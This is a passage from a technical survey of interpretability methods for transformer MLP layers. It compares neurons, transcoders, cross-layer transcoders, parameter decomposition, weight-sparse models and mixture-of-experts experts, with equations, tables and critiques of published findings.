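The vector $z$ holds the feature activations, and there are usually several times as many features as coordinates in $y$. Like a neuron, each feature has an input direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and an output direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

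$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activations, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser but increases the error. The output directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the output directions.

An SAE describes what the layer wrote but not how the layer computed it. Each SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, so tracing it back to the layer's input means going through all those neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder avoids this by reading the MLP input $x$ and predicting the MLP output:

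$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A trained transcoder can therefore take the place of the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used this to trace computations from layer to layer. If a feature in an early layer has activation $z_i$ and output direction $d_i$, and a feature in a later layer has input direction $e_j$, the early feature directly adds $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the later feature's input. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so we can tell from the weights alone which features could drive a given feature. In one trial, the researchers traced a GPT-2 feature back to earlier features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that it responds to semicolons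 in citations, and only then looked at the texts that activate it, which confirmed the guess.

In the toy model from the first section, both neurons are active in the context (1, 2), and the MLP output is (2, −1). With output directions rescaled to length 1, copies of the two neurons would have activations of 2.12 and 0.71, for a penalty of 2.83λ. A single feature, A, that writes along (2, −1) needs an activation of 2.24, for a penalty of 2.24λ. Both options reproduce the output exactly, so the single feature has the lower loss. In the context (−2, 1), only neuron 2 is active, and the lowest-loss solution is a feature, B, that copies neuron 2's output direction. A bias can keep B switched off in the first context. This transcoder reproduces both outputs exactly with one active feature in each context.

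#### The original results

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At equal sparsity, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder raised the model's prediction loss no more than replacing the layer's output with an SAE reconstruction. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. The researchers also rated 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

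The researchers compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. They kept a limited number of features or neurons in layer 10 and set the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to do as well. However, the researchers ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied across prompts, which ignores their effect on the output. Better attribution made neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement much smaller, so this comparison may overstate how many neurons the task needs. The ranking also hurt the transcoder's results, because its 24th feature raised all the years about equally and including it made performance drop sharply.

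### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

The same concept often activates similar features in many consecutive layers, which makes a traced circuit long and repetitive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these circuits with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

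$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

The activation function, JumpReLU, sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. All the layers train together on one loss:

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_{\ell,i}\right)$$

The norm in the penalty is the length of the vector formed by joining all the output directions of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

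Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement used 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model got the next token wrong or predicted it with more than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation. This local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, and the error terms themselves are unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, nearly all the activity at the scrambled words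 was in the error terms, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

One comparison measured the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features rather than to error terms. Averaged over many prompts, the change of method that raised this share most was switching from per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, to cross-layer ones. For one example prompt, the switch raised the share from 0.37 to 0.61, with 10 million features in both cases. Cross-layer circuits also have shorter paths from prompt to output. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer circuit. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer circuit contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer circuit merged into features in layer 1. Both kinds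 of transcoder did much better than neurons with the weaker activations set to zero.

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs while using a different mechanism. One example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, is a layer that computes absolute values. The layer needs only two ReLU neurons per coordinate, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but a transcoder can learn something else. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by changing activations in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers therefore treat a traced circuit as a hypothesis to test in the original model.

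Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran such a test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using per-layer transcoders on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an", because the noun will be "accountant". Features for "accountant" are already active at "is". Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an" on prompts the models had got right. Multiplying them by five raised that probability on prompts the models had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. The same interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a". These features help the model choose "an", whereas the six neurons from the previous section act once "an" is in the text.

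#### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders can shorten a circuit by leaving out steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built two-layer network. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. In the first layer, four neurons such as ReLU(a − b − 1) detect a difference within a pair. In the second, one neuron adds up their activations and subtracts 1, so it activates only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

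A per-layer transcoder learned this second step. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features activated. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to the answer. The loss favors this shortcut because writing to more layers adds little to an active feature's penalty. Four output vectors of equal length, when concatenated, are only twice as long as one, whereas four separate features would each incur the full penalty.

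Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, features in layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all the attribution in cross-layer circuits.

The two methods can also give different explanations of how a model does something. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders found features for lists of present-tense verbs that contribute to this prediction. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features and made the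 prediction look like pure memorisation.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the per-layer account could be wrong. The steering result makes that less likely, because the verb features influence the prediction in the original model. One reader of their post suggested that the case shows only that one transcoder missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages such misses. They propose penalising each output direction separately, but another reader who tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. For now, a cross-layer circuit is poor evidence that a model skips an intermediate step.

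### Neurons on the same tests

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ordinary MLP neurons in five models with a benchmark for SAEs. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The description score measures how well a language model can predict from a unit's description whether the unit activates. The probing score measures how well a few units can classify texts, for example by sentiment.

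| Units | Description score | Probing score | Variance of MLP output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 70% |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 64% |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 100% |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 16% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 100% |

The similar scores are less impressive given the results for random neurons, which show how easy it is to score well on these tests. On the description score, trained neurons are only about 30% of the way from random neurons to SAE features, while the ten most active neurons are about 90% of the way. "Nearly as interpretable" is therefore a fair description of strong activations but not of neurons in general. Strong activations also leave out most of the layer's output, as the 16% figure shows.

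Neurons did better than SAE features on a test of whether a simple concept, such as words that start with "S", is split over several units. However, random neurons also did well on that test, so the result is weak evidence in favour of trained neurons. SAE features were better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable.

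One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind from their top ten texts, without knowing their origin. The transcoder had 27 features with a recognisable pattern, against 15 for the SAE, 14 for all neurons and 18 for neurons limited to the ten most active. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to particular words or punctuation marks. For broader concepts the counts were 11, 9, 8 and 9, in the same order. With one judge and 50 units per group, only the transcoder's overall lead is large enough to be meaningful.

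Ye and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of unit score alike because they are the same units. They compared each transcoder feature's output direction with those of all the neurons in the layer. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66% were below 0.3 with every neuron. The unmatched features may be concepts that the transcoder separated out of polysemantic neurons, or they may be artifacts of the transcoder. Artifacts are a real possibility because earlier work found that SAEs learn interpretable features even from models with random weights.

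### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Rare and frequent features count equally in the 3.2% figure. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how often features activate in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. For a gated neuron, the input direction is again the sum or difference of its two input vectors. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a distinct cluster, and a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 for both directions separates them from the rest.

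The table shows the results for Gemma 3 at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. Each transcoder has about 262,000 features.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

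Neuron features activate on average more than ten times as often as other features, so they can make up most of the activity even when they are a small part of the dictionary. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size, which Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute to larger models having more neurons while the transcoder stays the same size. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of neurons only triples from the 1B model to the 27B model, while the share rises sixfold.

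The share of activations depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.7, the average over the second half of each model was 48%, 53%, 43% and 55% in the same four transcoders, with no steady rise. In Qwen3 1.7B it was only 14%. It is safer to summarize the share as about half in the later layers of Gemma than to cite the 82.8%.

A neuron feature usually activates on only some of the texts that activate its neuron, as feature B does in the toy example. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature activated about a third as often as its neuron. A neuron feature may therefore have a narrower meaning than its neuron, even though their weights are nearly the same.

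#### The Jacobian test

A transcoder that computes its output as the layer does should respond in the same way when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian measures this response. It is a matrix that gives the change in every output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. For a transcoder it is a sum over the active features, each with an output direction $d_f$ and an input direction $e_f$:

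$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's Jacobian as two long vectors and computed the cosine similarity between them.

In the toy model, feature A reproduces the MLP output for the stream (1, 2) with zero reconstruction error. But if A's input direction is (1, 1), like neuron 1's, its output changes incorrectly when the stream changes. Raising the first coordinate from 1 to 1.1 changes the MLP output by (0, −0.1), but changes A's output by (0.067, −0.033). The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is 0.67.

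In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone each reached a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma models, an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder and came close to the best possible score for any matrix built from that many terms.

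This is good evidence that the other features don't reproduce the layer's local response, but the test suits neuron features particularly well. The layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a copy of an active neuron automatically matches part of it. A feature that combines several neurons could correctly predict the effect of a large change, such as a different word in the prompt, and still score badly. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they tested only this first-order response, not faithfulness under interventions.

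#### Training again with another seed

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, which keep only the most active features for each token (here 64), on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity to a feature in the other transcoder was above 0.7 on both the input and the output side.

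In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of about a million, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features. The 22,000 recurring features are close in number to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

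Many of the other features changed little during training. Their input directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with almost zero for neuron features. Descriptions of these other features may therefore partly reflect the random seed.

However, the result depends on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features must represent something other than single neurons. Most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved well away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features. They claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer, which is too strong given this result.

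### What transcoders capture that neurons miss

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP output much better than an equal number of neurons. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average output. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a value above 1. A learned linear correction after the MLP layer reduced this error, but transcoders were still clearly better.

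The same correction reversed the ranking when Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with its MLP layers replaced. Corrected neurons had a lower divergence than transcoders in every model tested. They infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for predictions. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because the correction's training loss included KL divergence, while standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output. Even so, the two rankings show that measuring reconstruction error can't replace measuring the effect on predictions.

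Transcoder features also keep their meaning better than neurons do at moderate activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this by showing a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asking it which unit another excerpt belonged to.

Transcoder features and neurons differed most in detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 common pairs, the researchers found the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the pair from either word alone. A unit can do this well without representing the pair, so they also checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the selected transcoder features and 0.0% of the selected neurons. In Qwen3 4B, the result varied widely between transcoders. The figure was 21.7% for one transcoder and 2.6% for another with a simpler training loss,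 compared with 0.6% for neurons.

On 113 broader classification tasks, such as recognising toxicity or a language, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average in every model. Ye and colleagues found instead that learned features did slightly better on such tasks in Gemma 2 2B.

A transcoder can also combine neurons into a feature that is easier to understand. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder for this layer had features that responded only to "red". The output direction of one of these features was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions (cosine similarity 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best neuron alone). This is a single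 case, and another transcoder for the same layer produced only neuron features on that prompt, but it shows that a feature without a matching neuron isn't necessarily an artifact of the transcoder.

### Which units to start with

#### By layer depth

In roughly the second half of a dense model's layers, neurons are a sensible first choice, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits for short prompts, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features in the last third of the layers. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most a third of the features, and a smaller share of the most influential ones. A transcoder therefore adds more in early layers. It is also less clear in those layers whether the transcoder's features match what the layer computes, so testing them with interventions matters more.

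#### By behaviour

Neurons work well for narrow contrasts such as "has" and "have", where a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly faithful. In a study of addition covered later, the transcoder features with strong causal effects were also mostly neuron features. A transcoder is better for behaviour that depends on a particular phrase, or when the relevant neurons each respond to several unrelated things, as with "red".

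Neurons and per-layer transcoders are the better choice for finding out whether a model goes through an intermediate step, such as inferring Texas from Dallas before answering Austin. Cross-layer transcoders give a useful overview of a long circuit, but a step missing from their circuit may still exist in the model.

None of these units explains why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the circuit traced by Ameisen and colleagues showed that the model copied the letter "B" from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct.

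#### By budget

Neurons need no training, and Ameisen and colleagues note that their tracing procedure also works on neurons. After neurons, ready-made transcoders take the least effort to use. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, the open-source Circuit Tracer library supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, first with per-layer transcoders and later with cross-layer ones. Public per-layer transcoders also exist for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion.

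Training a new transcoder is worthwhile mainly for a dense model that someone will study repeatedly. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using a transcoder with fewer than four features per neuron in the layer. That rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons across its experts, so its transcoder would need over 526,000 features. They trained a transcoder with fewer features on such a layer, and it matched only about a quarter of the neurons.

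Their evidence comes almost entirely from dense base models, English text and strong activations, so the findings need to be checked again for chat models and weak activations. Anyone who trains a transcoder should reserve enough compute to train a second one with a different random seed, and first describe the features that appear in both.

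## Splitting weights into components and training more separable layers

A transcoder's features may not correspond to anything in the MLP layer it imitates. Parameter decomposition instead works on the layer's own weights, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple components. The model needs only a few of these components for any given token. Other researchers train new models whose layers are easier to separate into parts, or study mixture-of-experts models, which already divide their MLP layers into smaller networks.

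### Splitting a small matrix

The components are usually rank-one matrices, which have the form $uv^\top$. Such a matrix multiplies a fixed vector by a single number:

$$(uv^\top)\,x = (v \cdot x)\,u$$

It reads how far the input points along $v$ and writes that amount of $u$. The first weight matrix of the toy model's MLP layer has the two neurons' input directions as its rows, and one way to split it is

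$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component reads the stream's first coordinate, which separates "Paris" from "Rome". It adds that number to neuron 1's input and subtracts it from neuron 2's. The second component reads the coordinate for "the" and adds it to both inputs. Each component therefore spans both neurons, and a component in a real layer can span thousands. For the stream (1, 2), the components write (1, −1) and (2, 2), which add up to (3, 1), as before. For the stream (0, 2), the first component writes nothing, so we could delete it without changing the output.

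Splitting the same matrix by rows gives one component per neuron, but infinitely many other splits also add up to that matrix, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer any one of them.

### What the components have to satisfy

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choose among the possible splits by training the components to meet four conditions. First, the components have to add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small:

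$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Second, the model should need few components at each token. A separate network uses the model's activations to assign each component an importance $g_c$ between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed). Training penalises high importances.

Third, partly or fully removing any combination of unneeded components should leave the model's output unchanged. Training multiplies each component by a number $m_c$ between its importance $g_c$ and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and penalises the KL divergence from the original prediction. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1.

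This condition is stricter than deleting all the unneeded components at once. If one component raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the logit, so both count as needed. The condition also rules out a lookup table with one made-up component per training text. Each component could reproduce the model's output for its own text, but turning on components for other texts would change that output.

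There are too many combinations of $m_c$ values to try them all, so training samples them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method's predecessor, used random values. Bushnaq and colleagues also use values that an optimiser picks to do the most damage.

The fourth condition is that each component should be simple. Even a rank-one component can have two unrelated functions, one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, like a gated neuron. Training encourages such components to split by penalising one component needed half of the time more than two components each needed a quarter of the time.

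### Results in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. Of the 38,912 available components, about 10,000 remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Making four or eight times as many components available as in the smallest version hardly changed the number in use. Transcoders trained for comparison used almost all the extra features available to them.

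These counts include attention components. In layer 1 (counting from 0), 848 components remained in use, 386 in attention and 462 in the MLP layer. The MLP layer has far more than 462 neurons, but the low component count is poor evidence that the layer is simple, because Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition partly failed there.

Keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the discarded components still matter for much of what it learned later. The third condition also holds only against a weak adversary. An optimiser given 20 steps to find a harmful way of removing unneeded components reached a KL divergence of 0.83, and one given 160 steps reached 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict,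 since an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, but they expect much more robustness is possible.

#### Closing an angle bracket

After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The two largest positive contributions come from components in the second weight matrices of MLP layers 2 and 3. Each component reads a pattern of activations across its layer's neurons and writes one direction to the residual stream. Deleting the layer 2 component lowers the probability to 0.243, deleting the layer 3 component lowers it to 0.158, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. Other closing symbols, such as ")", then become more likely than ">". The two components therefore help determine which bracket comes next, while other parts of the model still make a closing symbol likely.

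The whole circuit is much larger than these two components. With everything else deleted, 14 components were enough to predict ">". When the circuit also had to withstand harmful partial removals, the search kept 158. A small circuit can predict well alone because deleting the rest of the model also removes whatever supports other answers. For example, after "The princess lost", six components gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

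According to *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post that announced the method, this casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods. That doubt is fair when the only evidence for a circuit is that it works alone. Removing the six neurons active after "an" changed the prediction, which is still good evidence that they matter, but the case that little else in their layers matters is now weaker.

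Bushnaq and colleagues also edited an MLP component by hand. They chose one in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with one that promotes "o". This raised the probability of a surprised face, ":o", as expected from the component's description. Fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They call their example cherry-picked.

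#### Components that meet at a neuron

After the weights are split, the nonlinearity still acts on the components' combined input to each neuron. When the toy model's stream is (1, 2), the first component alone would produce activations of (1, 0) and the second alone (2, 2). These sum to (3, 2), but the components together produce (3, 1). A full explanation of the layer therefore has to cover which components affect the same neurons at the same tokens.

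Bushnaq and colleagues found, using what they call a crude measure, that most pairs of components in the first MLP layer interact weakly. The exceptions were clusters of related components and a few components that interact with nearly all the others. A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that circuits that are all active at every token would be hard to separate with the decomposition method.

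### Larger pretrained models

The method explains an existing model in terms of its own weights, but a 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. In their announcement, republished by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach more or less ready to apply at scale, but the evidence from larger models so far doesn't support this.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the earlier method to the 12-layer GPT-2 small, but only for two sentences, which name the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. They found 96 active components. Two in the first MLP layer were specific to Bryant's name and one to Woods's, and suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer. The model may instead have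 stopped recognising the names. Asking it for other facts about the two athletes would help distinguish these explanations.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, change the training itself. They learn sparse features of the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder does, and let each feature switch one weight component on or off:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if feature } c \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

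Training makes $\hat{y}$ match the output of the weight matrix under study and makes the features reconstruct the stream. The error signal comes from the matrix's own output, so it doesn't have to pass back through the later layers.

In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 components each. In MLP layer 7, one component of the first matrix is active in texts that mention NBC, ABC or Fox. Its strongest link is to a component of the second matrix that is active in news contexts generally, which in turn links to later features for news, papers and tabloids. The layer seems to turn particular news organisations into a general news topic. Each link is a score that combines how often two components are active together with how well one's write direction matches the other's read direction. These scores are useful for finding possible dependencies,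 but only deleting the first component would show whether the second depends on it.

Cao and colleagues also compared methods on one MLP matrix from each of two models. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and must identify the one that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.20. In the editing test, they deleted the components with the most influence on a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. A score of 1 means the method did no better than deleting random components.

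| Method | GPT-2 small, intruder | GPT-2 small, editing | Gemma 2 2B, intruder | Gemma 2 2B, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| Transcoder, read as weight components | 0.54 | 3.0 | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The older method's components were no more coherent than chance in Gemma. However, both tests favour methods that learn activation features, because they give higher scores to components with coherent trigger texts and effects confined to a few features. Neither test measures whether the components make up the original weights.

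Cao and colleagues left the conditions on the sum and on partial removal out of the new method after finding that adding them had mixed or harmful effects. Their components can therefore imitate a matrix without adding up to it, which makes the method closer to a transcoder than its name suggests. The method also works on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they tested only an attention matrix there, so the evidence for MLP layers covers only models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

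### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

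A neuron in a model with sparse weights can read and write only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in ordinary models. Rotating the stream would fill a sparse model's weight matrices with nonzero numbers, while a dense model would stay equally dense.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

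One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark and write to two stream coordinates. One coordinate is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first coordinate to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The complete circuit has nine connections. The two neurons and the attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

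Explanations of other circuits are less complete. The explanation of how a model counts nested brackets leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels, which have 1,217 connections between them.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though clearer, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier.

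A circuit in a sparse model explains that model, not the dense one a researcher may care about. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations to and from those of an existing dense model. In one experiment, they changed a four-layer sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This shows that the bridge found a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model's MLP neurons compute that direction in the same way as the sparse model's.

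### Reading whole experts

Mixture-of-experts models have a coarser kind of sparsity, and developers already use them at scale. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether neurons in these models are easier to interpret than neurons in dense models. They studied 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming code and LaTeX. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of one to 64 neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the concept is not spread over many neurons.

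Single neurons in experts often reached near-perfect scores, while those in dense models did clearly worse. The advantage grew as the router picked a smaller share of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that expert neurons are less polysemantic, but their comparison favours experts in two ways. They report the best result for each concept, and a model with many experts has many more candidates. They also test each expert only on the tokens routed to it, which may exclude the texts most likely to activate its neurons falsely. Even a neuron that detects a concept almost perfectly among a test's examples can respond to something unrelated elsewhere. The results show that concepts are easier to find in single expert neurons, which is useful in practice, but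 they do not show that each neuron has only one meaning.

#### Labels for experts

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each expert, they ranked texts by the length of the vector it added to the stream, including the router's weight. A language model read the top 20 texts, along with the tokens that the expert's output promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model used the label to distinguish ten texts on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. The experts came from selected layers of three models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters.

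One expert in OLMoE's last layer is active inside LaTeX formatting commands and promotes closing brackets. Herbst and colleagues take such cases as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

A test of the labels used new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts and measured each expert's direct contribution to a target word. For a label about common phrases, the prompt might be "We need to address the elephant in the", with "room" as the target. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out about 80% of the time.

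OLMoE's router picks eight experts per token, so reaching the top eight means only that the router picked the expert. Higher ranks are better evidence that the expert promotes the target. The test adds up contributions in an ordinary run and removes nothing, although Herbst and colleagues call it causal. To establish what an expert does, one would still have to switch it off, both with and without letting the router choose a replacement.

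Of these approaches, labelling experts is the easiest to apply to a large existing model because it needs no extra training. The labels help show where to look first, but a single label summarises an expert's strongest effects and does not explain the computation inside it.

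## Following an output's effects through later layers

An MLP output affects the logits both directly and through later layers. Projecting the output onto the vocabulary measures only the direct effect, while ablating it measures the combined effect. The two results can differ in size and even in sign.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of ablating a layer's output. Each can be measured by patching:

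- **Total effect.** Ablate the output in the ordinary way and record the change in the logits.
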